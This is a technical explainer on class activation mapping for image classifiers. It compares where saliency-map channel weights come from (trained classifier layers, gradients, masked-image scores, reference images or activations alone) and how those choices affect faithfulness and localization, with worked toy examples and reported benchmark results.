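# External and self-derived weights in activation-map explanations, and which give more faithful saliency maps

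## How weighted activation maps become an explanation

Class activation mapping (CAM) methods explain the output of an image classifier. A CAM method multiplies each grid of numbers that one layer of the network produces for an image by a weight, adds the weighted grids together and lays the result over the image as a heatmap, or saliency map. Bright areas mark the parts of the image that count towards a class such as "dog".

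CAM methods differ mostly in their weights. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) describe calculating the weights as the main issue that recent CAM methods have tackled. Some methods take the weights from the trained classifier, gradients, test scores or other images, while others use only the activation maps themselves. Critics argue that external sources add bias and noise to the map. Whether they are right depends on how we define a good map and which sources we count as external.

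### From image to class score

CAM started with convolutional neural networks, which remain the easiest place to see how it works. These networks pass an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of values called an activation map. A layer with 100 filters therefore has 100 channels, each with its own activation map. High values mark where the filter's pattern is present. Training sets the numbers in each filter and so determines its pattern. Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* that early layers usually respond to colours and edges, and deeper layers to larger patterns. Pooling layers in between shrink the grids by replacing each small patch with its average or maximum.

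A network's last convolutional layer outputs many small grids called activation maps. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first CAM method, original CAM, which reviews date to 2016, when the paper was published. In two of the paper's networks, the last convolutional layer has 1,024 channels, each with a 14 × 14 activation map.

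A CAM method takes its activation maps from one layer, called the target layer, which is usually the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) explain in *Grad-CAM* that filters at that depth respond to meaningful things such as object parts, and their activation maps still record where those things are in the image. The fully connected layers that often follow lose this location information.

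Everything after the target layer is the head. It turns the activations into one number per class, the class score or logit. A last step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. A probability can therefore rise because a rival class has lost ground, with no new evidence for the class itself. Partly for that reason it matters which of the two numbers a method tries to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues use the score before softmax, while *Poly-CAM* (2022) describes a group of methods that work with the softmax output.

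### The weighted sum

The common formula is short:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k A_k\Big)$$

$A_k$ is the activation map of channel $k$, and $a_k$ is its channel weight. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The weight is usually a single number per channel, but some methods use a grid with a separate weight for each location.

Changing the weights $a_k$ can move the heatmap's peak even when the network and its activations stay the same. Suppose a layer has two channels, each a 2 × 2 grid. The first responds to striped fur and has 4 and 2 in the top row and zeros below. The second responds to grass and has 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 6 in the bottom row. If the weights for "cat" are 1 for fur and −0.5 for grass, the weighted sum is 4 and 1 in the top row and 0 and −3 in the bottom row. ReLU turns the −3 into 0, and the heatmap peaks at the top left, on the fur. If both weights are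 0.5 instead, the sum is 2 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 3 in the bottom row, so the peak moves to the bottom right, on the grass.

In the networks of Zhou and colleagues the formula has an exact justification. Their head does only two things: it totals each activation map (global average pooling, up to a constant factor), and it multiplies each total by a learned weight $w_k^c$ for the class. The order of the two sums does not matter, so

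$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y)$$

The inner sum on the right is the original CAM map. Its values add up to the class score, so the map shows how much each location contributes to the score. If the cat weights in the toy case came from such a head, the score would be 4 + 1 + 0 − 3 = 2.

The original CAM has no ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because they wanted only the features with a positive influence on the class, and they found that maps without it sometimes highlight more than the desired class. But after ReLU, the map no longer adds up to the class score. The toy map adds up to 5, while the score is 2.

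The identity also generally fails when the head has more layers. Selvaraju and colleagues call their weights a "partial linearization" of the network after the target layer, meaning that they approximate a complicated function with a simple weighted sum near the given image. So for most modern classifiers the formula approximates what the head does, and experiments have to show how closely.

Two more steps turn $L$ into a picture. $L$ has the size of the activation maps, so a 14 × 14 result must cover an image of perhaps 224 × 224 pixels, or 256 pixels per cell. Selvaraju and colleagues stretch the map by bilinear interpolation, which blends each cell into its neighbours. The soft contours of a typical heatmap come from this blending and not from any fine detail in the network. After that comes normalization, usually in the form that *Divisive Decisions* (2025) writes out:

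$$\mathrm{norm}(L) = \frac{L - \min L}{\max L - \min L}$$

The heatmap is rescaled so that its darkest point becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1. *SL-CBM* (2026) calls this step standard practice and applies it when scoring maps without human-drawn masks. Doubling all the weights leaves the rescaled heatmap unchanged, so only their relative sizes matter. The heatmap for a class the network scores as very unlikely can also peak as brightly as the one for its top prediction, so brightness ranks locations within one map but doesn't measure how strong the evidence was overall.

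### Faithfulness and localization

A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model's output depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of the whole function that the network has learned, and they concede that a fully faithful explanation would be a complete description of the model, too complex for anyone to read. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower, testable definition, under which altering the regions that a map ranks as important should affect the output. Insertion and deletion tests check this by restoring or removing pixels in order of saliency and recording the model's confidence.

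Localization measures how much the map overlaps a box or mask that a person drew around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel is inside the object's region. *Score-CAM* (2019) uses all the pixels and measures what share of the map's total brightness falls inside the box. It leaves out images in which the object fills more than half the frame, because almost any map would score well on them.

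Such scores are easy to compute and read, but they assume that a well-trained model bases its prediction on the object. According to *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020), evaluators make this assumption because the true features behind a black-box prediction are hard to find. Even where the assumption holds, a good map need not cover the whole object, because a few distinctive parts may determine the prediction.

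A classifier's prediction sometimes depends on the background as well as the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects from backgrounds in photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training and testing classifiers, and grouped them into nine broad classes. A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, labels one picture of an insect "insect" and gives the same label to the background without the insect. It mislabels the insect on plain black, and on three substitute backgrounds it is right twice and wrong once. A faithful map for this picture would have to put a good part of its brightness on the surroundings, so it would do badly on a localization test. A map that neatly outlined the insect would score well and look right, but it would mislead anyone who took it as an account of the prediction.

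How often this happens depends on the classifier. For models trained on the nine-class data, Xiao and colleagues estimate that about 35% of test images need their background for a correct answer. Models trained on all of ImageNet depended less on the background. Their accuracy fell by 6 to 14 percentage points when random backgrounds replaced backgrounds of the right class, compared with 13 to 22 points for models trained on a larger set of images from the nine classes.

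Newer classifiers still use the background to identify objects. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the object from ImageNet pictures and filled the hole with matching scenery. Six representative models still predicted the missing object's exact class for 13.3% of the pictures on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. Keeping the object but replacing its surroundings with a neutral background reduced accuracy by only 12 to 16 points, so most of the evidence is usually in the object. Localization is therefore a tolerable stand-in for faithfulness on many photographs but a bad one on some, and the two kinds of photograph can't be told apart from the heatmap.

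A map can also make the opposite error and highlight pixels that don't affect the classifier's output. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) tests for this with a classifier whose output cannot depend on the bottom strip of the image, about a quarter of its height. The correct brightness for the strip is zero, so the test requires no assumption about objects. Every CAM method tested except HiResCAM put some brightness there. Such an error cannot be detected from the map's appearance alone. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 method papers, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) make the broader point that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful.

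Akter and colleagues measured both localization and faithfulness on brain scans. They trained one tumour classifier normally and another with an added objective that makes its heatmaps more consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The added objective raised the pointing-game score, a measure of localization, from 27.24% to 36.02%. The faithfulness results were mixed. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a third test, which removes whole regions, stayed at 0.57. The study cannot rank CAM methods because it compares two trained networks rather than two sets of weights on one network, and it covers only one data set and one random seed. It shows, however, that a sizeable gain in localization can come without a clear gain in faithfulness. Earlier work had shown that cues outside the tumour can predict its type in this data set,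 which is a plausible reason to measure localization and faithfulness separately.

### Where the weights come from

Published methods take $a_k$ from five kinds of source. For example, *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the image with a set of reference images. Eigen-CAM, which Luque-Cerpa and colleagues list as gradient-free, applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

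| Source of the weights | Example | What the method does | Outside what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier layer | Original CAM | Reads off the learned weight between each channel and the class | The activation maps |
| Gradients | Grad-CAM | Averages, over each activation map, how strongly the class score reacts to small changes in it | The activation maps |
| Scores after masking or removal | Score-CAM | Masks the image with each activation map and records the model's confidence in the class | The activation maps |
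| Other images | DiffCAM | Compares the image's features with those of reference images | The model and the image |
| Activation maps alone | Eigen-CAM | Applies principal component analysis to the activations | Nothing (self-derived) |

Reviews more often divide the field into gradient-based and gradient-free methods, as *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) does. That division is useful for someone who cannot compute gradients on a deployed model. It is poorly suited to the dispute about external weights because it can group Score-CAM with Eigen-CAM, although Score-CAM reruns the whole network for every channel and Eigen-CAM never uses the head.

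Self-derived weights depend only on an image's activation maps, which are the same whichever class is being explained. Any heatmap made with these weights is therefore class-agnostic. In the toy case, no calculation on the fur and grass grids could produce one set of weights for "cat" and another for "lawn". *LaFAM* (Karjauv and Albayrak, 2024) presents independence from labels as an advantage, particularly for networks trained without labels, which may have no classes to explain.

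*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, a 2025 paper, argues that fixed external coefficients may introduce bias by giving some activation maps disproportionately high weights. It attributes this problem to Grad-CAM, but the coefficients it describes, those of the fully connected layer, are the ones used in the original CAM. Grad-CAM computes gradients for each image, and its weights match the classifier's only in networks with the original CAM's simple head. The paper then names Score-CAM as the method that addressed the problem, but Score-CAM's weights also come from the model's output, so the argument against fixed weights does not by itself support self-derived ones.

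"External" also covers two different situations. In one, the weights come from outside the activation maps but inside the model, as classifier weights, gradients and output scores do. Score-CAM uses new inputs, but they are masked copies of the same image, scored by the same model. The head computes the class score from the activations, so these weights carry information about what a faithful map should show. A map that ignores this information could be more faithful only if the weights were extracted quite badly. They may be, since Eshghi and colleagues note that gradients can vanish, saturate or become noisy. For this sense of "external", the question is whether weights from the head make a map more faithful than the activation maps alone can, or whether the errors in obtaining them outweigh the information they add.

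The reference images come from outside both the model and the image being explained. *DiffCAM* uses the network's features to compare the image with them, but it uses neither the prediction nor the classifier's decision boundary. A different set of references can therefore change the weights and the heatmap while the model's output for the image stays the same. The heatmap shows how the image differs from the references. It also shows what the output depends on if the classifier's decision depends on those same differences, which the comparison alone cannot establish.

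## Weights from the trained classifier and from gradients

Classifier weights and gradients give the same heatmap in networks with the simple head used in the original CAM. The heatmaps no longer match when the head has more layers, and most complaints about noise and bias in external weights concern these networks. The exception is a complaint about softmax, which applies even to the simplest heads.

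### Reading the weights off the classifier

The head that original CAM requires, global average pooling followed by one linear layer, also adds a constant for each class, called the bias:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \bar A_k, \qquad \bar A_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The mean of the original CAM map, $M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y)$, is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c \bar A_k = S_c - b_c$$

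Before any ReLU, then, the map accounts for the whole class score except the bias, which doesn't depend on the image.

Suppose an image shows a dog in the top left and a cat in the bottom right, and the target layer has three channels on a 2 × 2 grid. The first channel responds to the dog, the second responds to the cat, and the third responds equally at all four positions. The values below are listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right.

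| Channel | Activation map | Mean | "Dog" weight | "Cat" weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| $A_2$ | (0, 0, 0, 8) | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| $A_3$ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With no bias, the dog score is 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the mean of the dog map, (8, 0, 0, −4). The cat score is 1.5, which equals the mean of the cat map, (−2, 0, 0, 8). ReLU leaves one bright cell in each map, on the correct animal, but it also removes the −4 that lowers the dog score from 2 to 1.

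Critics call weights like these fixed because they are the same for every image. The objection has little force for this head, because the network multiplies the dog channel by 2 whenever it computes a dog score. A map with smaller weights would therefore describe a different classifier.

The main drawback of original CAM is that it works only with networks that end in global average pooling and a single linear layer. VGG-16 ends in several fully connected layers, so applying original CAM to it means replacing those layers and retraining. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, this change raised VGG-16's classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. The map also explains the retrained network, which may not be the one someone wanted to understand.

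### From trained weights to gradients

Grad-CAM removes the restriction by using gradients. The gradient of the class score with respect to one cell of an activation map is the rate at which the score changes when the value in that cell rises slightly. Grad-CAM's channel weight is the average of these gradients over the map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}$$

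The weights for all channels come from one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass, which computes the derivatives from the output back to the target layer, so no retraining is needed.

When a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, each cell enters the mean with a factor of $1/Z$, so every gradient in channel $k$ equals $w_k^c/Z$, and so does their average. The dog weights in the example become (0.5, −0.125, 0) and the map becomes (2, 0, 0, −1), a quarter of the original. Rescaling the heatmap removes the difference. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet among the networks with this kind of head. At their last convolutional layer, the gradients of the class score are constants fixed by training, so they cannot add noise that the classifier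 weights lack.

In a head where a fully connected layer directly follows the activation maps, each cell of each channel has its own weight, so the gradients differ from place to place. Further layers with ReLU units between them make the gradients depend on the image as well, because a ReLU unit passes on small changes only while its input is positive. Such heads have no single trained weight $w_k^c$ that Grad-CAM's average could equal. Up to a constant, the average measures the effect on the class score of raising every cell of the activation map by the same small amount, including cells where the channel was inactive.

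### What averaging over the map loses

Because of those empty cells, Grad-CAM can give a positive weight to a channel that lowers the class score. Suppose the three activation maps are the same, but the head has one fully connected layer and no pooling. Its "dog" weights are 2 in every cell of $A_1$, 0 in every cell of $A_3$, and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.5) in $A_2$. The cat channel, $A_2$, is active only in the bottom right, where it lowers the dog score by 4. But the average of its four gradients is +1, so Grad-CAM adds the channel with a positive weight and produces the map (8, 0, 0, 8). This map for "dog" highlights the cat as strongly as the dog because the average includes three gradients from cells where the cat channel is zero, which had no effect on the score for this image.

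Draelos and Carin's remedy, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}\,A_k(x,y)$$

Each channel now has a grid of weights instead of one number. In the example, the map is (8, 0, 0, −4), and its values add up to the dog score of 4. Draelos and Carin prove that the HiResCAM map shows how the head actually computes the score whenever the head is a single fully connected layer. They claim no such guarantee for deeper heads and know of no gradient-based method that has one for every architecture.

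To measure Grad-CAM's error, they had to build networks in which its maps differ from HiResCAM's. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that both ended in one fully connected layer without pooling, and fine-tuned them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. They then computed the distance between each heatmap and the contributions that the fully connected layer had added up. For the ResNet, Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always zero by definition, because its formula is the one used to calculate those contributions. The result shows that Grad-CAM's error occurs on real photographs as well as in constructed examples. It has little bearing on ordinary ResNets and DenseNets, where the two methods produce the same map at the last layer.

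Grad-CAM outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM. On the modified ResNet, its maps had an overlap score of 31.8% with the human-drawn masks, against 29.1% for HiResCAM, and crowd workers judged them bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the highlight beyond the locations the model used. They also show chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlights the heart and body wall for a lung finding, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs.

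An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues supports a similar conclusion. When they replaced every gradient with its absolute value, Grad-CAM's localization error on ImageNet fell from 59.65% to 58.19%. With the pooled head from the first example, the same change turns the dog map into (8, 0, 0, 4), so evidence against the dog counts as evidence for it. As Selvaraju and colleagues point out, most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test rarely penalizes this mistake.

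*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) argues that a plain average also favours patterns that cover a large area. Its hypothetical example has three activation maps of 80 cells each, with patterns covering 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 wherever a pattern is present and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the small patterns almost vanish from the heatmap. This would be a problem in a picture with several objects of the same class at different sizes.

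Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. Write $g$ for the gradient of the class score at a cell, $\partial S_c/\partial A_k(x,y)$. Then

$$w_k^c = \sum_{x,y} \alpha_k^c(x,y)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{S_c} g\big), \qquad \alpha_k^c(x,y) = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)}$$

The factor $e^{S_c}$ appears because Chattopadhyay and colleagues pass the score through an exponential to make the higher derivatives easy to compute. It multiplies all channels equally, so rescaling the heatmap removes it. For any non-zero gradient $g$, the fraction simplifies to $1/(2 + g\sum A_k)$. Among channels with the same positive gradient, a larger total activation therefore gives a smaller coefficient, which offsets the advantage of large patterns.

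The argument for Grad-CAM++ assumes that gradients are zero where the pattern is absent. With pooling and a linear layer, the gradients are equal everywhere, so the area of a pattern doesn't affect Grad-CAM's weight and the correction is unnecessary. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients before it combines the channels, so evidence against a class can no longer cancel evidence for it in the same cell.

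Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16, whose deeper head allows the correction to have an effect. Their main measure, Average Drop, is the average percentage by which the model's confidence falls when its input is the image multiplied by the heatmap. On ImageNet, the drop was 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC 2007, it was 19.53% with Grad-CAM++ and 28.54% with Grad-CAM, but masking the image with Grad-CAM's heatmap raised the model's confidence more often, in 21.43% of cases compared with 18.96% for Grad-CAM++.

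XGrad-CAM keeps a single number per channel and corrects the averaging by bringing in the activations:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{x,y} \frac{A_k(x,y)}{\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}$$

XGrad-CAM weights each gradient in proportion to the activation in its cell, so cells with zero activation contribute nothing. In the example without pooling, the cat channel's weight becomes −0.5 and the map becomes (8, 0, 0, −4), the same as HiResCAM's. The formula is based on two requirements. Conservation requires the map to add up to the class score, and sensitivity requires a channel's share of the map to match the change in the score from removing that channel. XGrad-CAM aims to meet both as nearly as possible, since a deep head generally makes it impossible to meet them exactly.

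Multiplying this weight by the channel's total activation cancels the denominator, so XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM maps always have the same total, though they can distribute it differently across positions. If the head's weights for the uniform channel $A_3$ were (4, 0, 0, −4), XGrad-CAM would give that channel a weight of zero and show nothing, while HiResCAM would show 4 in the top left and −4 in the bottom right.

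XGrad-CAM's weights are still external, because the gradients come from the head. Where the gradients are constant, the activation-weighted average equals the plain one, so XGrad-CAM reduces to Grad-CAM. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) reports scores for the two methods that match to the second decimal on ResNet-50 but differ on VGG-16.

### Saturated and noisy gradients

Better averaging cannot help when saturation makes the gradients uninformative. A score is saturated when it depends on a feature but is flat around the feature's current value. Suppose the dog score from a head rises with the total activation of $A_1$, up to a ceiling of 3. The total is 4, so the score is 3 and a small change in the channel doesn't affect it. All four gradients are therefore zero, and Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM all give the channel no weight, even though removing it would lower the score from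 3 to 0.

*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) replaces the plain gradient with a term based on integrated gradients, which accumulate gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. In the example, as the channel's total grows from 0 to 4, the gradient is 1 for the first three quarters of the way and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.75, and 0.75 × 4 recovers the full score of 3. But this fix for saturation introduces another outside choice, the baseline. Starting from a total of 3 instead of 0 would give an average gradient of zero. Score-CAM does not use gradients.

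Softmax itself causes saturation. The derivative of the probability $P_c$ with respect to its own class score is $P_c(1-P_c)$, which is 0.25 when $P_c$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $P_c$ is 0.99. Grad-CAM avoids this by differentiating the pre-softmax score.

The cause of noise is less settled. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) studied the gradient of the class score with respect to the image's pixels, which often looks like scattered speckle. Earlier researchers had attributed the noise to saturation or to sudden jumps in the gradient, which occur because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and its gradient changes abruptly where the pieces meet. Kim and colleagues object that nobody had rigorously verified either cause. They propose instead that irrelevant features pass through the network's ReLU units, which gives unimportant regions a non-zero gradient.

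To show that pixel gradients can mislead, Kim and colleagues covered the top-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a patch of random pixels, then trained a network on the altered images. The patch could not help to classify anything, and test accuracy hardly changed, yet the gradient maps still highlighted the patch. The experiment establishes that pixel gradients can highlight uninformative regions, but not why they do. Kim and colleagues add that some of the noise in gradient maps may still correspond to relevant features.

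The finding applies only partly to channel weights. Kim and colleagues observed that noise accumulates on the way back to the pixels because backpropagation multiplies gradients layer after layer. Grad-CAM stops at the target layer, usually the last convolutional one, before most of those multiplications. It then averages the gradients, which discards their locations but should also cancel some of the remaining random variation. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the average with the maximum gradient, localization error rose from 59.65% to 59.96%. They suggest that the maximum is less robust to noise, but a difference of 0.3 points is weak evidence. Gradient noise is a more plausible problem for early target layers and deep heads than for the last layer of a pooled network, where the gradients do not vary.

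### The shift that softmax permits

Oh and Noh's complaint applies to pooled networks as well. Softmax responds only to differences between class scores, so many different sets of classifier weights give identical probabilities. Add the same number $\delta$ to the weights of channel $i$ for every class. Each class score changes to

$$S'_c = S_c + \delta \bar A_i$$

Since $\delta\bar A_i$ is the same for all classes, it cancels in the softmax:

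$$P'_c = \frac{e^{S_c}\,e^{\delta\bar A_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}\,e^{\delta\bar A_i}} = P_c$$

The map does change:

$$M'_c(x,y) = M_c(x,y) + \delta A_i(x,y)$$

In the example with pooling, setting $\delta$ to 2 for the cat channel raises the scores from 1 and 1.5 to 5 and 5.5. If these are the only two classes, the probabilities stay at 38% for "dog" and 62% for "cat". The dog map changes from (8, 0, 0, −4) to (8, 0, 0, 12), so its peak moves onto the cat. Oh and Noh call this additive logit shift. They use "sign collapse" for the related case of subtracting a large constant from every weight. Subtracting 3 from all six weights here makes both maps negative in every cell, so ReLU sets every cell to zero, and the probabilities again stay the same.

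Original CAM is correct in both cases, since each map still averages to its class score. But if the prediction being explained is a probability, the class score itself is arbitrary. One solution is to explain a difference between scores. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) takes the gradient of the class score minus an aggregate of the other scores, such as their mean. For "dog" against "cat", the difference between the trained weights is (2.5, −1.5, 0) and the map is (10, 0, 0, −12), both before and after the shift.

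Ordinary training probably leaves only a small shift of this kind. Under cross-entropy, the standard training objective for softmax classifiers, the gradient-descent updates to one channel's weights add up to zero across the classes, so the average of those weights stays at its random starting value. That value is close to zero when there are many classes, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it further. Consistent with this, Piland and colleagues could reproduce Grad-CAM's maps with their mean-difference version on ordinary ImageNet networks. The algebra proves that classifier weights can mislead about probabilities, but not that they usually do. The possibility matters most if somebody trains a network to deceive.

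To remedy the shift, Oh and Noh freeze the trained network and add a copy of its head with new parameters. They train this second head to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. It ends in a sigmoid, which converts each class's score into a probability independently of the other classes, so a shift in the scores would change the output. The original softmax head still chooses the class, while the sigmoid head supplies the channel weights, with all negative weights set to zero.

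They tested the second head on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models, with five CAM methods and two networks. The table gives the Average Drop (in per cent, lower is better) for four of the methods.

| Network and method | Birds, softmax head | Birds, sigmoid head | Cars, softmax head | Cars, sigmoid head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, original CAM | 45.36 | 37.20 | 31.45 | 43.58 |
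| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 38.88 | 35.66 | 56.10 | 9.96 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ | 31.11 | 33.98 | 39.63 | 9.46 |
| VGG-16, XGrad-CAM | 38.56 | 38.04 | 50.59 | 9.69 |
| ResNet-50, original CAM | 44.17 | 13.86 | 48.86 | 3.77 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 46.38 | 19.07 | 29.53 | 3.66 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ | 43.15 | 18.88 | 24.68 | 3.65 |
| ResNet-50, XGrad-CAM | 46.38 | 19.07 | 29.53 | 3.66 |

The sigmoid head improved 17 of the 20 comparisons across all five methods, often by a large margin. Oh and Noh describe the gains as coming "without exception or trade-offs", but three comparisons did not improve. The largest reversal was for original CAM, the method for which the algebra is exact, where the drop worsened by 12 points with VGG-16 on cars. Original CAM and Grad-CAM also score differently on ResNet-50, where their maps should coincide. The two rows may therefore come from differently trained networks,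 so only comparisons within a row are safe.

The improvement is hard to attribute to removing the shift, because the experiment both changes the training objective and deletes the negative weights. Since activations after a ReLU are never negative, deleting negative weights can only raise the values in a map. That tends to produce a broader heatmap, which hides less of the image and could lower the Average Drop by itself. Oh and Noh also train the second head on the true labels, so it may not rely on the same channels as the softmax head that made the prediction. A map that is faithful to the second head may therefore not explain that prediction faithfully.

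### Setting the parameters for each image

Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, argue that the fixed parameters of CAM methods cannot adapt to differences in texture and detail between images. Their method, ADAPT-CAM, still uses gradients but estimates its main parameters separately for each input.

It starts from the gradient $g_k(x,y)$ of the class probability after softmax. For each channel it computes the gradient energy $E_k = \sum g_k^2$ and a curvature term $Q_k = \sum |h_k|\,|A_k|$, where $h_k$ measures how quickly the gradients change as the activation changes. A large $Q_k$ relative to $E_k$ is a warning that the gradient may hold only very close to the present activations. ADAPT-CAM reduces the influence of such channels with the factor

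$$\alpha_k = \frac{E_k^{\,p}}{(E_k + \lambda Q_k)^p + \epsilon} \approx \left(1 + \lambda\frac{Q_k}{E_k}\right)^{-p}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The image determines both parameters. $\lambda$ is a weighted geometric mean of $E_k/Q_k$ over the channels, so for a channel with exactly that ratio the bracket equals 2. The exponent $p$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when a few channels hold most of the gradient energy. The channel with the mean ratio therefore keeps between half and all of its influence.

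The next step combines this factor with the positive gradients and a measure of local contrast, $C_k$, which is the distance of each activation from its neighbourhood's mean, divided by the neighbourhood's standard deviation:

$$w_k = \sum_{x,y} \alpha_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_k(x,y)\big)\,C_k(x,y)$$

ADAPT-CAM then ranks the channels by $w_k$ and plays down those far down the list. The final channel weight is

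$$w_k^{\mathrm{final}} = \frac{w_k m_k}{\sum_j w_j m_j + \epsilon}, \qquad m_k = \exp\left(-\frac{r_k - 1}{K}\right)$$

Here $r_k$ is the channel's rank, and $K$ is the rank at which the curve of cumulative contributions bends most sharply. If $K$ is 10, the top channel keeps its full weight and the eleventh keeps 37%. The heatmap is the sum of the activation maps with these weights, lightly blurred.

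The rule has more fixed choices than the complaint suggests it should. The blurring has a constant width of 0.5, the neighbourhood is normally at least three cells wide, and $\lambda$, $p$ and $K$ are set the same way for every image. Grad-CAM's weight formula, by comparison, has no adjustable parameter, and with a deep head its weights already vary from image to image. The softmax shift does not affect ADAPT-CAM, because a change that does not affect the probabilities does not affect their gradients either. Near-certain predictions make those gradients small, but the final normalization cancels any shrinkage that all channels share.

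ADAPT-CAM adapts to the image using external weights, so adaptation does not require weights computed from the activation maps alone. Because it uses local contrast, however, it can reduce the weight of a channel that responds smoothly across a wide area, such as open water, even when the class score depends heavily on that channel. Sahar and colleagues ran their convolutional tests on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, whose classifier weights already divide the class score exactly at the last layer. ADAPT-CAM gives up this exact division, and the case for doing so rests on its benchmark scores, which were the best on almost every measure in Sahar and colleagues' own tests.

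## Weights from masked images and removed channels

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM get around saturated gradients by making a large change and recording the new class score. Score-CAM hides most of the image, while Ablation-CAM deletes one activation map and leaves the image unchanged. Either change can reveal the effect of the saturated dog channel from the earlier example.

A large change can give the network an input unlike any it was trained on. The network's score for that input may then be a poor guide to the original prediction.

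### Scoring masked images

The algorithm in *Score-CAM* has five steps:

1. Run the image $X$ through the network and keep the activation maps of the target layer.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The result is a soft mask, $H_k$.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel, so that only the area where the channel was active remains clearly visible.
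4. Run the network on the masked image and subtract the class score of a blank baseline image, $X_b$:

$$C_k = S_c(X \circ H_k) - S_c(X_b)$$

5. Turn the results into channel weights with a softmax across the channels:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp(C_k)}{\sum_j \exp(C_j)}$$

In the picture of the dog and the cat, the mask from $A_1$ shows only the dog's corner and the mask from $A_2$ only the cat's. Suppose that hiding a corner sets the activation maps to zero there, which is a simplification of what happens in a real network. With the pooled head, the dog score is 2 for the dog alone and −1 for the cat alone. The weights become 0.95 and 0.05, and the dog map is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0.4). The uniform channel $A_3$ has no usable mask because its maximum equals its minimum, so rescaling would divide zero by zero. The code has to skip it.

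The softmax in step 5 makes every weight positive, and activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the final ReLU in Score-CAM has no effect. The cat lowers the dog score, and original CAM gives the cat's corner −4, but Score-CAM makes that corner slightly bright. The softmax also cancels the baseline score, because step 4 subtracts the same number from every channel. The benefit of the softmax is a sharper contrast between classes. In a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the "cat" map in *Score-CAM* highlighted both animals without the softmax and separated them with it.

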